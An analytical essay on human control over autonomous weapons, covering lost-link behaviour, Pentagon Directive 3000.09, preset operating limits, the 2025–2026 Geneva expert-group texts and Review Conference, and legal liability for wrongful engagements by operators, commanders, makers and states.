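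Whether carrying on is reasonable depends heavily on how old the person's decision is. If a Switchblade loses its link ten seconds before impact, its operator was watching the target until then. A pedestrian walks about 15 metres in that time, so somebody could still step into danger, but a crowd is unlikely to have gathered. In ten minutes the same pedestrian could have walked 900 metres, and the operator's last view of the target is a poor guide to who is near it now. A designer could let the drone finish an attack only if the link failed in the last half minute or so, and otherwise have it break off. An enemy could then make the drones break off by jamming them earlier, but the rule would at least prevent attacks based on the oldest information.

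### The Pentagon's rules on ending an attack

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to a general default in its rule on engagements that go beyond the commander's intentions. Under the 2012 version, a weapon had to complete its engagement within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it could not, it had to end the engagement or seek more input from a human operator before continuing. The 2023 version added geographic area and other constraints to the timeframe. By Scharre's reading, the Department of Defense therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre also notes that the requirement for testing, training and similar measures is now softer. These measures once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

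Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes, and it finds nothing. It may then request more time from its operator. If the enemy has jammed the link, the munition can't make that request and has to end the engagement. The directive does not prescribe how. Flying home, disarming and crashing, and exploding in the air all seem to qualify, although they pose very different risks to people below.

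The rule also doesn't cover whether the weapon hits the right target. A munition that destroys a bus after 12 minutes, well inside the square, has stayed within the commander's time and area limits. Other parts of the directive address that risk, mostly by requiring tests and reviews before anyone uses the weapon.

The 2012 version had a more specific rule for lost communications, which covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms such as armed drones. If communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon had to be unable to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. It could still finish its assigned attack. This is a sensible compromise between returning to base and choosing targets freely, because jamming can't protect a target that an operator has already chosen.

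The 2023 version drops that sentence but indirectly keeps much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is still limited to targets that an operator has selected, and a drone intended to choose new ones after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review. Senior officials could have approved such a drone under the old text too. But engineers no longer have an explicit instruction for when the link fails, so they have to work out what is required from the definitions, which are based on what a weapon is intended to do.

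The gap is wider for supervised autonomous weapons, which the old rule on lost communications never covered. That omission mattered less in 2012 because, as Scharre explains, the supervised weapons exempt from senior review had people close enough to shut them down by hand. The 2023 exemption no longer requires people to be that close, so a data link may be the operator's only way to stop an attack.

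The directive arguably implies that a supervised weapon must stop by itself when it loses contact with its operator. The operator must be able to intervene even when the weapon fails, and the department's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications, but no one can intervene over a dead link. Under this reading, though, a remote air-defence battery would switch off whenever the enemy jammed it, probably just before an attack, and the department has already written that reducing failures doesn't mean never engaging targets. It would be better for the directive's next version to address this case directly, perhaps with separate rules for weapons that protect people and weapons that protect equipment.

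The Senate committee's draft defence bill, as Liang describes it, would not settle what a weapon should do when no one can take over, because its fail-safe for manual control also needs a person with a working link.

### Stopping the second wrong shot

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives another argument for keeping a person involved even if that person is often too slow. Scharre compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones that need approval for each engagement, and measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a weapon could do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment somebody corrects it. Damage potential depends on the task, the surroundings, how fast the weapon works and how long the correction takes.

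A weapon that stops after every engagement and waits for a person to approve the next one has what Scharre calls a natural fail-safe. If it begins to attack the wrong things, that person can halt it before it does more damage. An autonomous weapon might continue attacking until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type may share the fault, so many could fail at once and attack friendly forces, a risk that Scharre calls mass fratricide. Scharre acknowledges that people also make mistakes, but separate crews are less likely than copies of the same program to make the same mistake at the same time.

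Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an air-defence battery has 16 interceptors and can fire every ten seconds. Its software starts to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles. Ten such batteries run the same software, many friendly aircraft are nearby, and the crews don't warn one another.

| Human control | Wrong shots by one battery | Wrong shots by ten batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each shot; the operator recognises the mistake after the first | 1 | 10 |
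| Veto; the operator takes a minute to stop the battery | 6 | 60 |
| None | 16 | 160 |

Even the operator who takes a minute to respond prevents most of the damage and is therefore well worth having, although a Level 3 car relies on much faster takeovers.

One objection to Scharre is that a slow fail-safe limits the number of errors but does not prevent the first. In the table, even the operator who approves each shot lets one friendly aircraft be hit. The Vincennes killed 290 people by shooting down a single airliner. Scharre also worries about accidents that escalate a crisis, and one wrong shot may be enough for that.

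To prevent a wrong first shot, an operator needs evidence about that particular target, from a source other than the machine's label, before the weapon fires. Stopping a second wrong shot requires a working control and evidence that the first was a mistake. Evidence of the mistake can be much easier to get, since a pilot shouting over the radio, for example, is more convincing than an odd change of height on a display.

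Human intervention may still take too long. The Gettysburg had fired at the second jet well before anyone on the carrier's staff ordered a cease-fire. Crews were also beside the Patriot systems in 2003, as Defense One (2015) points out. Each Patriot incident destroyed one aircraft rather than a series of them, which fits Scharre's argument. But the ten days between the incidents were not enough for the Army to prevent the second.

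ARI proposes that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive it, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. That exclusion makes sense, because a delay can endanger a ship under attack. For the remaining weapons, five seconds is less than the seven to twelve that people in the driving experiments needed to take in the layout of a traffic scene. An operator might use the window to prevent a first wrong shot if they had been following the target. Otherwise, they would probably be more useful for preventing the next one.

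A loitering munition can attack only once, so the next shot comes from a different munition. Stopping that shot means reaching every other munition with the same software, including those already in the air. A munition in flight can receive an order to break off if its link is working. If the V2U works as Ukrainian intelligence describes, and the enemy is jamming the area, the order would reach only the V2Us that have not yet taken off.

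## Limits set before the weapon is activated

A munition that nobody can reach by radio still follows the settings its crew entered before launch. Many governments, lawyers and aid organisations therefore want commanders to exercise much of their control at that stage. The commander limits the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and the weapon may select and engage targets by itself only within those limits. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva, includes all four limits.

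A limit can work even if nobody realises that something has gone wrong. In the earlier example of faulty air-defence batteries that nobody stops, one battery fires 16 wrong shots and ten fire 160. If each battery had to stop after two engagements until a person reset it, the totals would fall to 2 and 20. But the battery would also stop after the second missile of a real attack, so against five missiles the crew would have to reset it twice while under fire.

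### Operating limits and the operational design domain

Operating limits resemble a car's operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed its driving system. In both cases, the machine may act alone only while certain conditions hold.

| | Driving system | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the bounds | Manufacturer, once for each feature | Commander, for each mission |
| Place | Road type or a mapped area | Search area, sector or defended zone |
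| Time | Time of day, mainly because of the light | Duration, mainly because the situation changes |
| Speed | The car's own | The target's |
| Weather | Usually included | Not among the four limits |
| Type of target | No equivalent | Included |
| Number of actions | No equivalent | Included |
| What happens at the bound | Request to intervene, or a stop | Hold fire, abort, return or another default |

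The row on speed shows why limits are harder to enforce for a weapon than for a car. A car can stay within its speed limit by braking, but a weapon has to measure how fast somebody else is moving, and the measurement may be wrong.

Target type has no equivalent in driving because a car is meant to avoid hitting anything. It can usually brake for an obstacle without working out whether the obstacle is a lorry or a bus. With a weapon, the lawfulness of an attack may depend on that distinction.

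The lack of a weather limit is a gap, because a commander could respect all four limits and still send a munition into thick fog when its makers had tested it only in clear air. The Geneva draft deals with this separately, in a request that states test weapons in realistic simulations and make sure commanders and operators understand what the weapons can and can't do. In practice, a weapon needs limits based on the conditions in which engineers have shown that it works, and the commander's limits for the mission should fall within them.

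### A ship's automatic mode

Suppose the captain of a ship near a coast expects sea-skimming missiles from the east. The captain allows the ship's guns to fire automatically for the next 20 minutes, but only at objects that approach within a 60-degree sector, fly faster than 200 m/s and stay below 500 metres. The table shows how these limits affect civilian aircraft in that sector during those 20 minutes, and what happens if the captain loosens them to cover other threats. The speeds and heights are assumed but typical.

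| Civilian aircraft | Original limits: over 200 m/s, below 500 m | Drones added: over 40 m/s, below 500 m | High-flying missiles added: over 200 m/s, any height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising (250 m/s, 11,000 m) | Excluded by height | Excluded by height | Not excluded |
| Airliner climbing (150 m/s, 3,000 m) | Excluded by both | Excluded by height | Excluded by speed |
| Airliner about to land (75 m/s, 400 m) | Excluded by speed | Not excluded | Excluded by speed |
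| Helicopter to an oil platform (70 m/s, 300 m) | Excluded by speed | Not excluded | Excluded by speed |
| Light aircraft (55 m/s, 450 m) | Excluded by speed | Not excluded | Excluded by speed |

The original limits exclude all five, because civilian aircraft that fly fast also fly high. This is a strong safeguard, and it doesn't depend on an operator's reactions. But the limits also exclude a propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 m/s. If the captain lowers the speed limit to include the drone, three kinds of civilian aircraft become possible targets, and no speed limit reliably separates the drone from the light aircraft.

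To deal with missiles that dive from a great height, the captain could raise the minimum speed to 350 m/s. This would exclude the cruising airliner even with a strong tailwind, but it would also exclude a missile flying at 300 m/s, which would then get through.

Limits on sector and time can help where a limit on speed can't. If the helicopter flies to the platform at fixed hours, the captain can switch on the automatic mode between flights. This works only if the timetable is right and the helicopter keeps to it.

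None of these limits protects friendly fighters, which can fly low and fast. The captain would have to send returning jets through a corridor outside the sector or switch the automatic mode off until they had landed. The second method would probably have failed aboard the Gettysburg in 2024, because people aboard believed all friendly aircraft were already back.

Iran Air 655 is a more encouraging case for preset limits. The Vincennes' equipment measured the airliner's altitude correctly, at about 3,000 metres, so a 500-metre ceiling in the software would have prevented an automatic shot. Captain Rogers could still have ordered a manual one, unless the ceiling also applied to manual fire.

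### Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, argue that limits set in advance are usually not enough. They start from what a human is supposed to contribute and name three roles:

- **Fail-safe actor:** a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage.
- **Accountability attractor:** a person is involved closely enough for a court to hold them criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law.
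- **Moral agency enactor:** a person, and not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

People have to fill all three roles for every weapon, but the amount of control this takes depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore propose "bridge rules" of the form "if the weapon does this, here, in this way, then a human must have at least this much control". The "if" part covers what the weapon does (such as defending or attacking, and whether it attacks people or objects), where it operates (especially whether civilians or friendly forces may be present), and how it works (including whether it loiters, learns or coordinates in a swarm). The "then" part uses Noel Sharkey's five levels with slight changes.

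| Weapon and use | Control required |
|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | A human selects the target, alone or from a program's suggestions (levels 1 and 2) |
| Attack on a target that people chose during planning | A human approves the attack (level 3) |
| Attack on people or crewed vehicles where no civilians are present, such as the high seas or a desert | A human approves the attack (level 3) |
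| Purely defensive weapon that attacks only objects, in predictable surroundings | A human supervises and can veto (level 4) |
| Weapon that loiters, learns or swarms | Normally levels 1 and 2 |
| Weapon with no human involvement after activation | Not acceptable (level 5) |

A single fixed level of human control would suit some of these weapons badly. If every shot needed approval, ships could not use Phalanx in automatic mode against a salvo of missiles. If control during planning were enough for every weapon, as the Dutch government once proposed, a commander could release a munition that loiters for nine hours with no further duty to watch it. Under the bridge rules, the same drone might need only a human veto when it defends empty sea against other drones, but a human choice of target when it flies over a town.

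The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. Crews can fire several at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, because a person chose the tanks. But Brimstone can also search a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out, and attack what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for the kill box. An early version that worked only by searching was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

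They call this arrangement "boxed autonomy" and think it falls short of meaningful human control, unless the area and time are so tightly limited that a person can still be identified as the one who decided on the target. This exception may be a larger concession than it looks, because it implies that limits set in advance can substitute for a human if they are narrow enough. It leaves open how narrow they must be.

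The model's weakest point is the veto for defensive weapons. By the earlier estimates, the operator of a close-in gun has no useful time to veto a first shot, so nobody can act as a fail-safe for that shot. The other half of the rule protects civilians instead, through operating limits that require the weapon to attack only objects and only in predictable surroundings.

The default in the first row is also politically demanding, because states would have to agree internationally on every exception before they could use a new weapon with less control. Amoroso and Tamburrini want international agreement because national policies can change. They note that senior US officials can override the Pentagon's own directive. But a navy facing a new kind of drone is unlikely to wait for other states to agree.

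### When the limits fail

An enemy wants the weapon to fail, whereas a self-driving car uses roads that its manufacturer can map, and most other drivers want to avoid a collision. An enemy that works out that a ship fires automatically only at fast objects from the east can send slow ones or attack from the north. It can also hide a rocket launcher under a civilian lorry's cover, which may protect the launcher and puts every similar lorry in danger. Commanders can change the limits often and keep them secret, but this makes it harder for their own pilots to stay outside them.

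A car's automated driving system should detect when the car leaves its operational design domain. How well a weapon can do the same depends on the type of limit. A timer and a shot counter are inside the weapon and need no outside information. A search-area boundary is less dependable, because a munition whose satellite navigation is jammed may cross it without detecting the error. Limits on a target's speed, height and direction depend on sensors. If Iran's investigators are right that a misaligned radar showed Flight 752 coming from the wrong direction, a sector limit would have applied to the wrong part of the sky.

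Target type is the hardest limit to check because the software that checks it is the same software that might misclassify the target. Restricting the Patriot battery to missiles would not have stopped it from firing at the Tornado in 2003, because its software had classified the jet as a missile. The British board advised basing the criteria on weapons that Iraq was known to have. That would have narrowed the limit, but some friendly jets might still have met the criteria.

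A weapon can also stay within all its limits after the reason for them no longer holds. A commander may choose a five-kilometre square because no civilians live there, but a family could drive into it twenty minutes later, and the time and area limits would stay the same. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 17 kilometres in 20 minutes, so to be sure that the square will stay empty for that long, the commander would have to know about traffic that far outside it. For a two-minute search, the distance is under two kilometres.

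The best argument for short durations is that the longer a munition searches, the more civilian vehicles it can mistake for targets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six civilian lorries an hour pass through a search area, that the software mistakes one lorry in 50 for a rocket launcher, and that the munition does not find a real launcher first. The chance that it attacks at least one lorry is about 4 per cent in 20 minutes, when two pass, and about 30 per cent in three hours, when 18 pass. Smaller areas also reduce the risk, since fewer lorries pass through them.

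The smaller the search area and the shorter the search time, the more the commander has to know about where the target is. A search for any launcher in 25 square kilometres needs little intelligence, but a one-minute search of a single farmyard is useful only if someone has good evidence that a launcher is there. At that point the commander has more or less chosen the target, and most of the military advantage of a weapon that finds its own targets is gone.

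The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also proposes restricting targets to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as examples. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and may lose that status before a weapon arrives. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers. A tank's military nature doesn't change with its use, so a commander's decision to attack one doesn't go out of date as quickly.

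Limiting the weapon to targets that are military by nature would probably prevent many of the worst mistakes. It also makes targets easier for the software to recognise, because a tank is easier to distinguish from a bus than a lorry is. But it doesn't protect friendly forces, whose tanks and fighters are also military by nature, or people who happen to be near the target. A mobile radar is a lawful target wherever it goes, but the enemy may have parked it next to a school since the munition took off.

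### The Geneva texts

The Geneva experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a proposal that most others support. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore draft rules without settling whether the rules would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026.

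The draft of 18 December 2025 says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

- Keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
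- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission.
- Make sure that the weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The measure on deactivation comes closest to requiring a human fallback, but the words "and/or" make human intervention optional. A munition that disarms itself after 20 minutes would comply even if no one could stop it during that time. The draft also does not define "timely". No other provision requires that a person be able to intervene in time.

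A separate, stricter paragraph in the December draft prohibits the use of a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Operating limits therefore serve a legal purpose, since a commander who sets no bounds on time or area would have trouble showing that the effects were limited.

By August 2026, paragraph 36 of a new draft contained the requirement for human judgement and control, with practical measures in four subparagraphs. The ICRC wanted to keep that level of detail. It objected that the drafters had removed the restriction to military objectives by nature, which it traced to the last measure in the December list, and asked the group to restore it. It also proposed a ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, which would rule out a sentry gun that fired at people by itself but still allow an anti-tank weapon. The ICRC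 finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon could attack people autonomously without a serious risk of killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

The group was still rewriting the provisions on the human role the day before its session ended. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meetings, records that In den Bosch presented another revision on 3 September. It removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other issues because delegations could not agree whether to use "shall", which some thought sounded like a treaty, or "should", which might have weakened existing duties. The chair treated the paragraphs on human control as a package and moved their discussion to an informal meeting that evening.

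The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The December draft used the phrase "human judgement and control", which the adopted report changed to "control and human judgement". "Human" described both nouns in the draft, but a government could now argue that it describes only "judgement", and that a boundary programmed into the weapon counts as control.

The chair, In den Bosch, summarised the report a week later at the preparatory committee for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, according to the transcript. The report requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and adds measures to reduce risk during the weapon's life. The summary does not mention any duty to keep a person able to intervene in time.

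The report also settles, for now, which weapons it covers. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!, quotes the definition. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because this definition depends on capability, it covers a weapon that could work this way even if its crew approves every shot. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on what the weapon is intended to do.

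According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record, hours before the adoption, how the group understood the related phrase "specific group of targets". The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the targets themselves, as with a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system is still an autonomous weapon. A limit on target type therefore makes such a weapon safer, but the rules still apply to it.

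The adopted wording covers components "operating together", while the December draft required them to be "functionally integrated". The chair thought the two wordings meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one radar may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and the combination can change during the mission. If Sari is right, the weapon's components cannot always be determined in advance. This would also affect operating limits, because a commander who set them for a launcher and one tested radar might find the launcher firing on data from a drone that nobody had tested with it.

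### What governments say control requires

Turkey joined the consensus but stated its own interpretation of the report, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that the report creates no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. This is a clear example of the operating-limits approach, in which a human sets the bounds and the weapon operates on its own within them.

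Russia told the preparatory committee that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and suggested that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. If states choose for themselves, one might decide that a weapon is under human control only if it searches a farmyard for two minutes, while another might accept a weapon that searches a province for ten hours.

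According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. This is consistent with the Pentagon's directive, which already requires weapons to stay within a commander's time and area limits but allows officials to waive the senior review.

Austria told the same committee that humans must always remain in control. It called the adopted report well below its expectations and said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to begin on the basis of the report. In August, the ICRC had likewise called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations despite the missing prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged the final text sufficient, although it did not reflect all the group's progress.

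Governments could agree on the words "control and human judgement" while disagreeing about whether a person has to do anything after activation. The agreement is still useful because Russia and Turkey have both accepted a text under which some human control is necessary. In a later dispute about a particular weapon, other governments can ask them to explain what that control was.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

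The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The coalition Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, listed 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

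The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

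The drafters may find it easier to be precise while the legal form is undecided, because governments can agree to details without yet being bound by them. But a government that expects a binding protocol will resist any detail it might later have to obey, which may make precision harder.

A good first step would be to revise the "and/or" in the December draft. The drafters could require a person who is able to stop the weapon wherever the engagement leaves enough time and the link works. Where either condition fails, as with a close-in gun or a jammed munition, they could require both automatic deactivation and tight limits on area, duration and number of engagements. States could then keep their fastest defences, but could no longer use a timer in place of an operator who had plenty of time to act.

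## Who answers for a wrong engagement

A person who can stop a weapon may still fail to do so, and someone then has to decide who is to blame and who pays. Legislators in Britain and Germany have already had to settle this for cars, because J3016 assigns the fallback but not the liability when the fallback fails. The two countries' rules differ in how they treat the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car.

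### The British user-in-charge

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* doesn't use SAE's levels. For cars like those at Level 3, its main legal category is the "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could control the car while an authorised feature drives it. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person is immune from liability for any offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. The immunity doesn't cover an unpaid toll or a missing licence.

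When the car issues a "transition demand", the Act's term for a request to intervene, the user has a set period in which to take over. The user's immunity ends with that period, even if they never touched the wheel. The exception is when the car then fails to handle the unanswered demand as its authorisation requires. For example, a user who slept through the demand is not guilty of what happens because the car failed to stop safely.

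Someone who takes over just before a crash also gets some protection. If the car created the danger, they are guilty only if their driving falls below what one could expect of a careful and competent driver in the same circumstances, such as having only two seconds before impact. But an accused person who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had run out, which could be hard without the car's records.

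One offence a user can commit is to switch on the feature when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's condition makes this dangerous. If somebody dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

Each self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for the way it drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Regulators can fine this company, and withholding safety information from regulators is a crime. Victims can claim from the car's insurer, which can recover the money from whoever was at fault.

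The immunity does not appear to be available yet. Section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* received Royal Assent, and the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027.

### German drivers and obvious errors

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the road while an automated system drives, provided they stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must take over when the car requests it, or when it should be obvious to them from the circumstances that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. The car's keeper, usually its owner, pays for injuries even without being at fault, up to a cap that legislators doubled to €10 million for automated driving. The car has to record every change of control, request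 to intervene and technical fault.

A 2021 amendment allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. A "technical supervisor", who may be far away, must be able to shut the vehicle down and approve manoeuvres, but does not have to watch it constantly.

British and German law differ most when a car makes an error that it does not detect. In Britain, the user keeps immunity if the car issues no transition demand, however plain the danger, while in Germany the driver must still react to what is obvious. A weapon that mistakes an airliner for a missile also issues no request for its supervisor to take over. The supervisor would not be responsible for the result under a British-style rule, and under a German-style rule would be responsible only if the error was obvious, which it rarely is on a display that shows a symbol and the word "missile".

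### What a prosecutor has to prove against an operator

Weapons law has no equivalent of the user-in-charge, so lawyers must apply general rules. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) treats violations of the law of war, wrongful acts by states and war crimes by individuals as related but separate categories. A mistaken engagement may fall into some of these categories but not others.

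To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor normally has to prove intent. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, and an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out intent. An operator who shoots down an airliner after mistaking it for a missile has therefore not committed this crime, even if the mistake was careless. In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command disciplined 16 of its personnel but did not call the attack a war crime, because its investigators found that those involved had not known they were firing at a hospital.

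Negligence is easier to prove, and national military law punishes it. In the United States, a prosecutor charging dereliction of duty has to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it.

An operator with a veto is accused of failing to act, which criminal law generally punishes only when the person was able to act. Pressing a button takes less than a second, so almost any operator is able to in a narrow sense. But the operator also needs a reason to press it. With eight seconds and no information except the label, a careful operator might well have let the interceptor go. The case would be much stronger against someone who had followed the track for two minutes and ignored a civilian transponder code.

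### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

A commander can answer for their own decision to switch a weapon to automatic mode. Their responsibility then depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the risk.

Suppose tests show that the software mistakes one airliner in 10,000 for a missile, and 200 airliners a day pass within range. A commander who leaves the automatic mode on all day and night should expect such a mistake about once every 50 days. If the commander switches it on for only 20 minutes, during an expected attack, the chance of a mistake is about 1 in 3,600. A court could call the first decision reckless and the second reasonable, even though both commanders had read the same test report. The British offence of engaging a car's automation in an obviously dangerous state is a fairly good model for this, since it applies to a decision people make while they still have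 time to think.

Even recklessness may not be enough to convict someone of a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

Commanders can also answer for crimes by their subordinates. According to Georgetown Law's *Introduction to International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, a prosecutor has to establish that the accused was the superior of the people who committed the crime, knew or should have known about it, and failed to prevent or punish it. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Software can't form criminal intent, and the operator may have made an honest mistake.

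Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". They developed the idea for Lavender and Gospel, programs that Israel has used in Gaza to recommend targets to people. It would close part of the accountability gap, but judges would have to drop the requirement that somebody below the commander had a guilty mind. The commander could then be convicted of a serious crime after an accident in which nobody had a guilty mind. Treating the system's activation as the commander's own act seems simpler and fairer.

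*Command Responsibility* (2021) instead uses the doctrine to work out what human control should consist of. Commanders have never controlled each engagement directly, even when people fire every shot. They answer for how their forces operate as a whole. The article therefore proposes that an autonomous weapon must allow its commanders to understand its capabilities and limits, restrict at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. None of this requires an operator to react quickly. Investigation adds to the protection that operating limits provide, because a commander who can't find out why the battery fired can't prevent it from happening again.

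### Why the maker usually escapes

A carmaker designs the automation, sells it to people who can't inspect it, and can correct a whole fleet with one update. These are good reasons to hold the company responsible. A weapon maker may have just as much influence over its software, but American courts have largely protected weapon makers from liability.

The leading case began with a drowning. David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash at sea in 1983 but could not get out. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

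1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat effectiveness, and that the government should make them. It also expected contractors to pass the cost of any liability on to the government through higher prices.

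The defence would cover many targeting errors. If an army approves criteria so broad that a descending jet meets them, as one met Patriot's in 2003, the maker has followed the army's instructions. If a programming error makes the software depart from the approved criteria, the second condition is not met and the maker loses the defence. Machine learning may be an awkward case because nobody writes down the rule by which a trained model distinguishes an airliner from a missile. An army can specify an error rate, but a claimant could argue that the government never approved a precise design.

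Makers have further protection from claims that arise in combat. Families of passengers killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both. Congress had kept the government's immunity for combat activities in wartime, and the court applied the same reasoning to the contractors.

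After *Koohi*, the families had no claim in American courts against either the maker or the government. Victims would lose little if responsibility simply moved from the maker to the government, but here they could sue neither. The buyer can still withhold payment or demand corrections under the contract, but the families get nothing from that, and an army that approved the faulty criteria has little reason to complain about them.

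### What makes a state responsible

A claimant against a state has to show that the act was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The first is easy to show when a regular battery fires, because soldiers' official acts count as acts of their state, even if they disobeyed orders. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) applies the same principle to wrongful acts that involve AI. The Geneva experts had also agreed in their 2022 report, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, that it applies to autonomous weapons.

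Proving a breach is harder. The claimant doesn't generally need to prove criminal intent, but the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, not to be right every time. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake about a target.

When a weapon hits an airliner, aviation law can help hold a state responsible. The Chicago Convention requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found that Russia had breached its obligations under international air law in the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. Russia rejected the finding, and such a ruling doesn't guarantee compensation.

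A state can also pay compensation without a ruling. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting legal liability.

### Sparrow's gap and Elish's crumple zone

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using highly autonomous weapons would be wrong because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, and with these weapons nobody could. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and that they determine less of its behaviour as it learns from experience. It would also be unfair to blame the officer who sends it into battle, because the officer does not control which target it picks. Nor does Sparrow think the machine can be blamed, since nobody can punish it meaningfully. He compares such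 a weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to be responsible for every killing but is not responsible enough to bear the blame.

One reply is that an officer who uses an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking the risk, as an officer who fires inaccurate artillery near a town would be. Sparrow considered this comparison and thought it failed for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the artillery officer takes a chance on where a shell will land, but the shell doesn't choose a target.

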